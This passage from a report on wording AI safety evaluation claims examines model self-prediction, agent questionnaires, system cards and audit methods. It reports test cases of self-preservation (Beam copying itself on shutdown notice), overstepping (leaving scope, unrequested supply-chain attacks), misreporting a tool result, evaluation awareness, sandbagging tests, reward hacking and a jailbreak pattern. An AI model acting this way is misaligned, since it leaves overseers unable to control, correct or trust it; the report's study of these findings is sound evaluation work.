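| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The extra information helped, but the models used it no better when the question was about themselves. When they were given the exact questions, their answers fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing how AI assistants usually behave. An evaluator who can't test a model would do better to look up how similar models behaved than to ask it.

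The models' descriptions of themselves may have been of little use on the test of exam knowledge because little was specific to each model, only about 4% of the reliably measured variation. That doesn't explain the result on some tests of agents, where the share was about 97% and the descriptions were no more useful.

The models were also biased in their own favour. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, although its measured rates varied. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

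Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data don't rule out a small improvement. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed that behaviour, so the trained model partly described how it had behaved before the training. The evaluations were public benchmarks, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect whether the models recognised the benchmarks.

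Models also have trouble with much narrower predictions. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models five worked examples and asked whether they could still answer a further question correctly without some of the examples, such as the last one. The researchers then removed those examples and asked the question. The models' claims matched their behaviour 52% of the time on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did better, at roughly 77% to 84%.

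A model can get a middling score on this test without being able to predict which problems it will solve. Llama3-8B's predictions matched its results 54% of the time on one set of mathematics problems, but in every match it had predicted failure and then failed. The test also covers only whether a model will answer correctly, so it provides little evidence about whether the model will be honest.

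Other researchers asked models how an input would have to change for them to answer differently. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that the models' later answers often disagreed with these explanations. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also found such explanations unreliable.

### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety benchmarks resemble questionnaires. They describe a situation in a few sentences, often list possible actions, and ask the model to choose one or judge them. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor basis for claims about how agents built on the same model will behave.

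In one of their examples, the questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A deployed agent might instead learn this from one cheerful email about a software update, mixed in with messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a folder of files. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself, and doing so would take many small actions. The agent would also see the result of each action before choosing the next, and might have a memory and a planning procedure that the questioned model lacked.

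A model's answers about a hypothetical situation could still predict its actions in two ways. The model might respond to the description exactly as it would to the real situation, but this is unlikely because what it sees and can do differs between the two. Or it might recognise that the situation is hypothetical and predict its own behaviour accurately. Blandfort and Pawar's results count against this second possibility, because on their test of harmful behaviour by agents, the models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of only +0.19 with what they did.

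Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments, which they call preliminary evidence, in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests as agents. A questionnaire could still be useful despite a difference in rates, since models that give worse answers might also behave worse as agents. But evaluators have to demonstrate this before using the answers as a forecast, for example by building agents with a known dangerous tendency and checking whether the questionnaire identifies them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat, where a written answer is the behaviour that matters.

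### Which claims have a record

Forecasts of common behaviours in ordinary chat have had modest success. For three releases, OpenAI's simulations were usually right about the direction of large changes, and their estimates of rates were typically accurate enough to be useful for planning. If a developer expects 200 false claims in 100,000 responses and gets 300, the forecast has still given it a rough idea of how many reviewers it needs. But so far, using the previous model's rates as estimates for the new model has been about as accurate as using the simulated rates.

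Williams and colleagues report no successful forecasts of very rare failures, of uses that arrive with a new model, or of a new agent's behaviour after release. Forecasts of these kinds have no track record yet, good or bad. Models' predictions about themselves have a poor enough record that evaluators shouldn't rely on them without separate evidence.

An evaluator who predicts how a shelved model would have behaved can only cite the method's record with released models, which usually looked safer in tests than shelved ones.

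## How published evaluation reports word their claims

OpenAI could score its simulation forecasts because each one gave a rate for a defined behaviour. Few claims in published evaluation reports are that specific. Developers often condense months of testing into a paragraph or a one-word rating, and readers have to work out whether that summary covers only the completed tests or also how the product they use will behave.

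### Cautious methods and confident conclusions

In November 2026, Reflection AI described Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes both carefully limited and sweeping claims, sometimes about the same test.

One test covered prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. With a protective policy in its prompt, Beam carried out the attacker's goal in none of 560 episodes on one benchmark. Reflection AI explains that a score of zero means "no observed successes in these episodes, not a zero failure rate" against other attacks. It adds that every episode used the same fixed attack, so the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Reflection AI thus limits its claim to the sample. The 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate for that attack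 at about 0.5% if the episodes were independent, but they reused 60 user tasks, so the real bound is probably higher.

Reflection AI also studied loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer monitor, correct or stop a model. It wrote 16 scenarios and ran an automated audit of each 20 times. Each scenario gave Beam an ordinary task and, separately, a chance to weaken one of the controls on it. The company cautions that the audits "do not establish that the model could complete such an action" against real controls, or that it would do so in deployment.

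When Reflection AI rates the risk, it writes that Beam's "audit elicitation rates are low and task-driven rather than self-preserving". The elicitation rate is the share of audits in which Beam attempted or carried out a clear violation. It was zero for resisting shutdown and for subverting oversight, 0.1 for tampering with evaluations and 0.3 for unauthorised persistence. All the persistence cases came from one of three scenarios. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, began copying itself to an outside workspace and never disclosed this.

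If the judge model discarded few audits, Beam did this in roughly 90% of the runs of that scenario. The average over all 320 audits would be about 8%, but calling that rate low would misdescribe the one scenario where the behaviour was common. "Task-driven" is a causal claim based on the reasoning Beam wrote down. An evaluator could test it by giving Beam the same shutdown notice with no unfinished job.

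The word "never" needs similar care. Gray Swan, a security company, gave Beam a hacking exercise that it could solve without leaving the authorised targets. Reflection AI reports that Beam "never left scope" and states that there were five episodes, so readers can see how little evidence supports the word. With no departures in five episodes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of leaving scope is about 45%. When Beam could complete the exercise only by leaving scope, it did so in four of five episodes.

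Gray Swan also used an automated attacker that tried up to 200 times per scenario to get harmful help from Beam. Reflection AI reports how often a single attempt succeeded and in how many scenarios at least one attempt succeeded. In several areas, such as hacking and influence operations, single attempts rarely worked but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. A report could describe these results as "attacks rarely succeed" or as "a persistent attacker usually succeeds". For example, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 87% of the time.

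### A trial with 20 people

The gap between evidence and conclusion is widest in a trial of how much a model helps novices plan how to produce a dangerous virus. Twenty people without a scientific education took part, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, both downloadable models. They had five hours and no other help. An expert scored their written plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI accurately writes that Beam showed less assistance "in this sample". It then says it can only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

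The conclusion that neither model gives novices substantial help covers all novices, despite the modest wording "can only conclude." One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar novices who would do so runs from under 1% to about 45%. The trial also couldn't measure "uplift," which means improvement over what people could do otherwise, because it compared only two models with each other and had no group working without a model. The many zeros do suggest that most of these novices got little useful help in five hours. They don't show that novices in general would get no substantial help, especially from Kimi K3, since one of its ten users got much further than the rest.

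Reflection AI lists most of these weaknesses itself, including the small sample, the lack of statistical significance and the restriction to one pathogen. It also describes the trial as only one piece of evidence about biological risk.

The safety chapter concludes that Reflection AI has demonstrated that Beam "maintains rigorous safety without compromising performance". The claim is generic, and the measured rates vary widely with the cases. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's main conversational tests, but refused only 64.6% of the high-risk requests in a biology benchmark. In simulated sessions where a malicious user pressed Beam to take harmful actions, it complied in 14.5% of cases. The company calls that rate low, although five of the 12 comparison models had lower rates. Readers who accept all these figures could still disagree about whether Beam's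 safety is "rigorous".

### Summaries in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that "Sonnet 5 poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". This is better understood as a judgement about several kinds of evidence than as a forecast. It specifies no behaviour, period or rate, so nobody could score it after release.

The same summary reports that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, even though assessed risk rose. One possible explanation is that the risk also depends on how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved, and Sonnet 5 is the most capable Sonnet model so far. In a separate paragraph, Anthropic adds that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. This affects how far to trust the risk judgement, but a reader who quotes only the first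 sentence will leave it out.

A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". "Shows" limits the claim to what Anthropic observed, and "new" makes it a comparison with earlier models, one of which, Fable 5, Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. A hurried reader could easily miss both words and think the sentence means that Opus 5 has no concerning alignment properties at all.

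Anthropic begins its comparison of Mythos 5 and an earlier model, Opus 4.8, with the words "In tests of its behavior". That phrase is enough to limit the comparison to behaviour in the tests, which is what the evidence covers.

The phrase "no evidence" is harder to interpret. In one investigation for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Researchers examined the network's internals and concluded that the model had already worked out the right answer and used it instead of the tool's output. Signals associated with deception appeared only after the model had written the false report.

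Anthropic then writes, "We have no evidence that this behavior generalizes to other forms of deception", and calls such generalisation a theoretical concern. The sentence describes only Anthropic's evidence, but readers may take it to mean that the behaviour does not generalise. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for other forms of deception. If they had given the model a hundred other opportunities to deceive and found nothing, "no evidence" would be informative. The passage describes no such search, so it does not establish whether the behaviour generalises.

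Headings can also be stronger than the findings beneath them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". No set of tests could establish the first half of that heading directly, since a model might hide such goals. But Anthropic argues separately, in part by discussing evaluation awareness, that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment. This structure lets readers see which premise the conclusion depends on and dispute it.

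*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises the card's openness about its limits but finds that "some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant". It objects that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that most of the evaluators are from the same model family. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

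Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 grades transcripts more favourably when told they come from Claude. It varied whether the prompt attributed the transcripts to Claude or to another company's model. As Anthropic notes, this doesn't test whether a grader recognises its own work without being told.

### An evaluator that declined to conclude

Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and chose not to give an alignment assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite page 118 of a 2026 Anthropic document for this. According to the passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo "did not find any instances of egregious misalignment" in preliminary testing, but the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that it could learn little from its tests about whether the model was aligned without much more work.

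The first of these statements summarizes the sample, and most readers would find it reassuring on its own. The second is a caution against treating the first as evidence about deployment. It means that an aligned model and a misaligned one might both have behaved well in these tests, not that the model is misaligned.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader gives a model a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned model would always pass the test. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the reader's estimate to about 2%. If a misaligned model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%. The recorded result is the same in both cases, but in the second it is hardly worth reporting as evidence of alignment.

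Commentators disagree about how much Apollo's decision should have worried Anthropic. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, another critique on LessWrong, criticises the system card for treating the decision as a procedural footnote instead of an alarm. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that evaluation awareness was not yet distorting the results much, but expects later models to recognise tests better and mention it less. The system card passage that thezvi quotes reports that Anthropic's measure of such mentions had improved since Opus 4.5, but that further analysis suggested Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

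The critics have a point that readers comparing results across models may overlook a missing assessment, because it has no score to put in a table. But if Anthropic had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, readers would have had no reason to discount that finding.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo handled a similar problem differently with GPT-5.5. Apollo tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by leading the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the control samples. Apollo reported both findings, so a reader can conclude that GPT-5.5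 did not underperform in this test but still doubt that it would behave the same way if it saw no sign of one.

### Labels and headlines

A short label can be repeated without the findings that qualify it. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's rating of an older model, GPT-4o, as a "Medium" risk for persuasion. The model's text only "marginally" crossed the threshold from low risk, and its voice stayed below it.

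Reflection AI rates Beam "Limited" and defines the term in a way readers are unlikely to guess: "no material shift in the offense-defense balance attributable to the model", relative to comparable downloadable models. The rating therefore compares the world after Beam's release with one in which Reflection AI never released it. Nobody can observe that second world now that the company has released Beam.

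A model rated "Limited" can still know a lot that would be useful to an attacker. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 models and well above the expert reference score of 31%. Beam was still rated "Limited" for biological weapons, and four other models scored within about one percentage point of it. Each model in a series could deserve the rating while the most capable model available to an attacker steadily improved.

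Headlines omit test conditions in the same way. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off.

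The Next Web covered the result under the headline "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests". The headline includes the word "simulated" but omits the rate, the use of an early version of the model and the missing classifiers. The table uses invented wordings to show the effect of shortening the finding further.

| Wording | What is missing | How a reader may take it |
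|---|---|---|
| "With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of simulated runs." | Details of the tasks | A summary of the sample |
| "GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs." | The classifiers, the version and the simulation | A rate for the product |
| "GPT-6 Astra attacks targets outside its task." | The rate as well | A general habit of the model |

Customers use Astra with the classifiers on, so a claim about how often it would do this without classifiers is counterfactual for their product. The 29.2% figure doesn't measure how many such attacks the classifiers stop, which might be most of them or very few.

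The result also shows that an unqualified comparison, such as "Astra stays within scope better than Sol", can mislead. That claim fits OpenAI's own test of authorised scope, where Astra did far better than Sol, but not the Institute's simulation, where Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. Both results may be accurate, because the tasks and test conditions differed.

A single reported number can depend on a decision about what to count. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Excluding those successes cut the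 estimate to about 6 hours. More than half of the first estimate depended on counting shortcuts as successes, so the statement "GPT-5.4 has a 13-hour time horizon" could mislead readers about what the model can do.

### What reporting guidance covers

Several bodies have published guidance on evaluation reports. Most of it covers what evaluators should disclose about their methods rather than what they may conclude.

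In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to state whether a test supports a claim about capability, safeguards or how systems compare, and to explain how closely the test reflects that claim. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI asks them to describe it as "performance under that harness and budget, not as a measured capability ceiling". It cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. In such cases, the report should call the result a lower bound.

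To claim that safeguards withstand expert attackers, a report needs results from a test that used the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. A weaker test supports only a claim about simpler attacks.

A footnote excludes tests of misalignment and propensity from the guidance, because evaluators need to learn more about how the harness affects such tests. The guidance therefore doesn't cover claims like "very low alignment risk", even though they are among the hardest for readers to interpret.

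The AAIMES Network's advice on what evaluators should share, published on the Canadian government's website, applies to all kinds of evaluations. The network asks evaluators to report the technical details, the purpose of the test, the kind of use it represents, its limitations and any conflicts of interest. A test might represent ordinary users, or criminals who rephrase the same request hundreds of times. The network wants readers to have enough information to judge how broadly a result applies, but it mostly leaves that judgement to them.

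It also accepts that evaluators must withhold some material, such as successful attack methods and questions about weapons. Readers then have less evidence to check a conclusion against, so its wording matters more. But full disclosure doesn't prevent overclaiming. Reflection AI published the size of its virus-planning trial, the median scores and the outlier, but drew a conclusion those results don't support.

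An author who uses NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy has to specify in the conclusions whether a score covers only the test questions or similar ones too. But NIST designed this distinction for tests with correct answers, and a claim about a propensity such as dishonesty must also state the set of situations it covers. Samadi notes that in its broader framework for managing AI risk, NIST warns against using metrics outside their intended setting and asks developers to document the risk that remains after safeguards.

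STREAM, a reporting standard that began with chemical and biological evaluations, mainly sets out what developers should disclose about these evaluations and about how the results informed their decisions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to governing what developers conclude. Developers who follow its safety chapter have to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, and identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that judged a risk "very low" because its model behaved well in tests would therefore have to consider whether that judgement would still hold if the model had recognised the tests. The code doesn't dictate the wording of a public system card.

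## A wording for each kind of claim

Most guidance leaves evaluators to word their own conclusions. An author can avoid many of the problems in published reports by first deciding which kind of claim the evidence supports, then choosing a wording that includes the details a reader needs to judge the claim. The table gives examples for eight kinds of claim, all about the invented agent that made 3 false reports in 400 runs. Several examples use further invented results.

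| Kind of claim | Example | Details the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | "The agent made a false report in 3 of 400 runs." | The system, the tasks, the test conditions and the definition of a false report |
| Existence claim | "The agent can report tests that it never ran. It did so in run 212." | A record of the case, the number of attempts and any prompting towards the behaviour |
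| Bound | "The agent deleted no files in 500 runs. For similar runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.6%." | The number of runs, whether they were independent and what counts as similar |
| Deployment forecast | "In April, 1% to 11% of the agent's final messages at the hospital will contain a false report. We will check 1,000 of them against the logs." | The population, the period, the interval and the way to check it |
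| Conditional on safeguards or access | "If a customer leaves the log checker on, it will block most false reports. It caught 96 of the 100 we planted." | The safeguard's settings, the customers who have it and the failures the evaluator tried |
| Counterfactual | "Without the sentence about the client, and with the rest of the prompt, the tools and the model unchanged, the rate of false reports would have been about 10% instead of 40%." | The changed condition, what stays fixed and how the evaluator tested the change |
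| Disposition | "In small projects, breaking the tests raises the agent's rate of false reports from about 0% to 15%." | The feature that varied, the range tested and whether the evaluator varied it deliberately |
| No conclusion | "We do not know how often the agent makes false reports in sessions longer than an hour, because we ran none." | The open question, the reason it is open and the evidence that would answer it |

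One case is enough to support an existence claim, but readers need to know how hard that case was to produce. OpenAI suggests that evaluators who can measure success over repeated attempts consider the expected cost per success. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $4, an attacker can expect to pay about $200 for a success.

A comparison of two systems combines two observed results, so readers need the details of both. If each system ran in software tuned to bring out its best performance, OpenAI wants the report to label the result a comparison of systems. Without that label, readers may credit a model with an advantage that came from its software.

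The hospital forecast uses the earlier calculation for a customer with broken tests in 30% of its tasks. It names a population and a period so that the evaluator can't later pick whichever customers fit it or keep asking for more time. The interval determines which results would count against it. A random sample of 1,000 messages would make the check precise enough to be useful, since it would usually measure a true rate of 4.5% to within about 1.3 percentage points. The evaluator should also state that the forecast assumes broken tests in 30% of tasks. Then, if the sample showed a rate of 20%, the evaluator could check the logs to see whether the hospital had more broken tests than expected or the agent had behaved differently.

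The reader of a counterfactual claim has to know what changes and what stays the same. The example about the client's sentence names one edit, which an evaluator can make, and claims a rate rather than the outcome of a particular run. When no one can create the condition, as with a March release that the developer cancelled, the author should call the claim an estimate and name the tests or similar models it is based on.

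Claims about dispositions are easy to overstate. An evaluator who has only noticed that false reports were more common in projects with broken tests shouldn't write that breaking the tests "raises" the rate.

### Auditing a claim with TRACE

These sentence forms suit an author who starts from the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues start from a claim that someone has already made and ask how much of it survives if the model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. Their procedure is called TRACE, for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation. An auditor follows these steps:

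1. Quote the claim word for word. Define the behaviour, the scoring rule, the deployment in question and any limit that the claim sets.
2. Build test-like and deployment-like contexts for the same tasks. Ask people who don't know which is which to tell them apart, and list the cues that distinguish them.
3. Find out what evidence is available. Anyone with access to the model can measure its behaviour and read what it writes about being tested, but reading its activations usually requires the developer's help.
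4. Run the tasks in both kinds of context and estimate the evaluation differential, the rate in the test-like contexts minus the rate in the deployment-like ones. Then remove the suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. Classify the claim and rewrite it so that it asserts only what the evidence supports. This is the restricted claim.

The classification has four types. In the table, the agent misreports 0.75% of its work in test-like contexts.

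| Type | Claim | What the auditor finds | What remains of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The agent can report tests that it never ran." | Any differential | The whole claim, for the tested system and conditions |
| Degraded | "The agent misreports 0.75% of its work in deployment." | A higher rate in deployment-like contexts, but no reliable estimate of how much higher | "The rate in deployment is probably above 0.75%." |
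| Inverted | "The agent misreports at most 2% of its work in deployment." | A differential of −3 percentage points, which puts the deployment rate at 3.75% | Only the test result |
| Undetermined | Either of the two claims about deployment | No way to estimate the differential | A weakened claim, with a note of the missing evidence |

A claim's type depends on both its wording and the model. With a differential of −3 points, "at most 2%" is false, but "at most 5%" is still true. An upper bound can also be stable if the auditor has verified that the test brings out the behaviour at least as often as deployment does.

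A claim can be undetermined for practical reasons, such as a lack of access or money, or because the task exists only as a test, as with some contrived red-teaming scenarios.

The audit report shows the original and restricted claims side by side, with the reason for the change. It also has to state how the auditor built the contexts, the model's version and sampling settings, the estimated differential with its uncertainty, and the share of the original tasks that the auditor reran.

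An auditor who can measure the differential well hardly needs the four types, because measuring it requires measuring the rate in deployment-like contexts, and the report could give that rate instead. The types are more useful when an auditor knows only the direction of the differential, or has to decide what to do with a claim that a developer has already published.

Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to three published cases, without new measurements. One is OpenAI and Apollo Research's work on training models to take fewer covert actions. Vishwarupe and colleagues restrict the claim to a reduction in covert actions under the reported test conditions. They don't accept the result as proof of a lasting reduction in deployment, because part of the reduction came from models recognising the tests. They couldn't determine whether a claim about a safe limit was inverted, because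 the published work gives no usable limit.

Their treatment of the other cases is less consistent. They label the programming claim, based on SWE-bench Verified, "undetermined" and the destructive-coding claim a "candidate" for inversion. Anthropic's tool found signs of test recognition in both tests. The second label is hard to justify, though, because nobody had measured whether the models behaved differently on the same tasks in realistic contexts.

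Vishwarupe and colleagues say the most immediate priority is an audit with new measurements, done together with a leading developer. Until someone does one, we won't know whether two auditors would classify the same claim the same way. A developer who chose the deployment-like contexts alone could pick ones that resemble the test and find no differential, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to contest the choice.

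### Rewriting "The model rarely misreports its work"

An author can turn this sentence into a restricted claim in six steps:

1. Name the system. "Version 2 of the agent, with its standard prompt and tools, rarely misreports its work."
2. Name the behaviour that the evaluator scored. "It rarely reports work in its final message that is missing from the log."
3. Replace "rarely" with the count. "It did so in 3 of 400 runs."
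4. Add the test conditions. "We ran 400 programming tasks once each, with the log checker off. No task took longer than an hour."
5. Add an interval for similar tasks. "The 95% interval for the rate is about 0.2% to 2.2%."
6. Write a separate sentence about deployment.

The finished version might read:

> In 3 of 400 programming tasks (0.75%), the agent's final message reported work that was missing from the log. We ran each task once, using version 2 of the agent with its standard prompt and tools and with the log checker off. No task took longer than an hour. For similar tasks under these conditions, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.2% to 2.2%. We have not measured the rate in customers' sessions, which often last all day, and we cannot estimate it from these results.

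The sentence about deployment stands apart so that nobody applies the interval to customers' sessions.

If all 3 false reports came from the 20 tasks with broken tests, the report should say so. Otherwise, a customer with many broken tests would expect far too few false reports. If the developer knows enough about a customer to make a forecast, as in the hospital example, the forecast can replace the last sentence.

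Headlines and summaries need a short version of the claim, and the author should write it before somebody else does. "The agent misreported 3 of 400 test tasks" is only two words longer than the original sentence.

### A safeguard and a recognised test

Suppose a developer claims, "The filter prevents the agent from writing malware." In the test behind this claim, evaluators sent 200 plainly worded requests for malware. The agent produced working code for 2 of them with the filter on and for 120 with it off. A restricted version would be:

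> Of 200 plainly worded requests for malware, 2 produced working code with the filter on and 120 did with it off. Our testers did not rephrase a request after a refusal, so we have no result for attackers who do.

The original claim's own evidence contradicts it, because "prevents" allows no exceptions. The restricted version also shows how much of the protection comes from the filter.

The sentence about rephrasing matters because a determined attacker can get very different results. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used OpenAI's coding agent to build software that inserted the pattern into a conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. A test with plain requests would have missed this. OpenAI also warns that testers with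 an unrealistically large budget can make a danger look more likely or more severe than it is.

For a claim about a recognised test, take Apollo's check on whether GPT-5.5 deliberately underperforms. A hurried author might write, "GPT-5.5 does not underperform on purpose." A restricted version would be:

> GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 99.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the task, when it had reason to think that high scores could block its release. In 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the control samples. We draw no conclusion about how it would perform if it saw the same incentive but no sign of such a test.

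In TRACE's terms, the broad claim is undetermined. To test it, the evaluator would have to make the incentive less conspicuous, perhaps by putting it in a document the model comes across while doing other work, and check whether the signs of recognition appear less often.

### How readers understand probability words

None of the research described here used AI evaluation reports, but readers of other technical reports have had similar trouble with words like "rarely" and "very low".

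The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed scale of probability words and prints it in every report. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey of how the public understands these words. The survey collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed, with lower and upper limits. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

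The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, with the scale available as a separate table. The other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's estimates matched the IPCC's meaning more often and differed more clearly from one term to another. They also varied less between languages.

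Even so, only 40% of the people who saw the numbers gave matching percentages, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that some participants' own views about the climate may have influenced their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions.

Budescu also blames the scale. Participants had said what the words meant to them in daily life, and the researchers used the American answers to draw new boundaries. About 40% of the British and Australian estimates for the IPCC sentences fitted the new boundaries, while 26% fitted the official ones. Budescu considers the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" much too narrow. Estimates fit wider ranges more easily, which may explain part of the gain.

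A developer that rates a risk "very low" without defining the term gives readers less help than the IPCC, which defines its terms. Readers who interpret "very low" the way the survey's participants interpreted "very unlikely" will think the risk is higher than the developer meant. A developer could publish its own scale, but the survey suggests it should still print the number beside the word each time.

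### How readers understand general statements

A sentence with no probability word can also mislead. *Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% contained at least one generic statement about their results, such as "Women view high-level positions as equally attainable as men do". *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) reports that such statements made up 16% of the sentences in abstracts but 40% of those in the shorter "highlights" that some journals print. Studies with more participants were no more likely to contain generic statements, so broader wording didn't reflect more evidence.

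In three experiments with 1,578 readers, the same researchers found that readers judged findings more important when the summary was generic than when it was more specific. In one generic summary, people with dysphoria (a persistent low mood) "are less sensitive to positive information". In a more specific version, "some people" with dysphoria "were" less sensitive "under certain circumstances".

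Writers and readers can also take the same generic to imply very different frequencies. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes experiments by Cimpian and colleagues about a fictional creature called a lorch. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" even when told that fewer than half of lorches had them, but participants given only the sentence inferred that over 90% did. Similarly, an evaluator might honestly write "The model deceives users" after seeing deception in a third of runs, and a reader might conclude that it deceives nearly all users.

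The past tense may not solve this problem. Clelland and Haigh had 101 adults read 18 real health headlines, each in one of three versions. For example, "Exercise helps teens quit smoking" could become "helped teens" or "helps some teens". Adding "some" made the findings seem slightly less important and less general, but changing the tense made no detectable difference.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) did find an effect of tense. They asked 432 people to rate research conclusions on five-point scales and put the same questions to two chatbots in 100 sessions. Compared with generics, conclusions in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower for how widely they applied and 0.05 points higher for credibility. Conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" scored 0.30 points lower for how widely they applied, but also 0.14 points lower for credibility.

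The two experiments may disagree because more than half of the people in the later one held postgraduate or professional degrees. The past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied more among psychologists than among laypeople. Changing "misreports" to "misreported" may therefore lead specialists, but not the general public, to read a claim more narrowly. A count such as "3 of 400" at least makes the exceptions explicit, as "some" does, though neither experiment tested counts.

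People seem to want findings reported with some caution. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording was best, 64% of people chose "This study suggests that" and only 6% chose the generic wording. Many rejected "might" as too vague. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 52% of its answers, and both chatbots judged the findings to apply more widely than laypeople did. A chatbot's summary of an evaluation report may therefore leave out limits that the report's author included.

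Evaluators could adopt a remedy that psychologists have proposed. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) recommends that the discussion section of every empirical paper identify the populations to which its findings should apply and justify that choice. These are populations of situations and materials as well as people. The paper would also state which features of the study a replication must preserve. SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* likewise begins by asking for a clear description of the intended population.

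For the invented agent, such a statement might be: "We expect a similar rate in short programming tasks with the same prompt and tools, because the rate did not differ between the four programming languages we tested. We do not expect the rate to hold where many of a project's tests are broken. A repeat of this evaluation should keep the share of broken tests at 5% but can use other languages." The statement gives a reason for each expectation, and another evaluator could prove it wrong.

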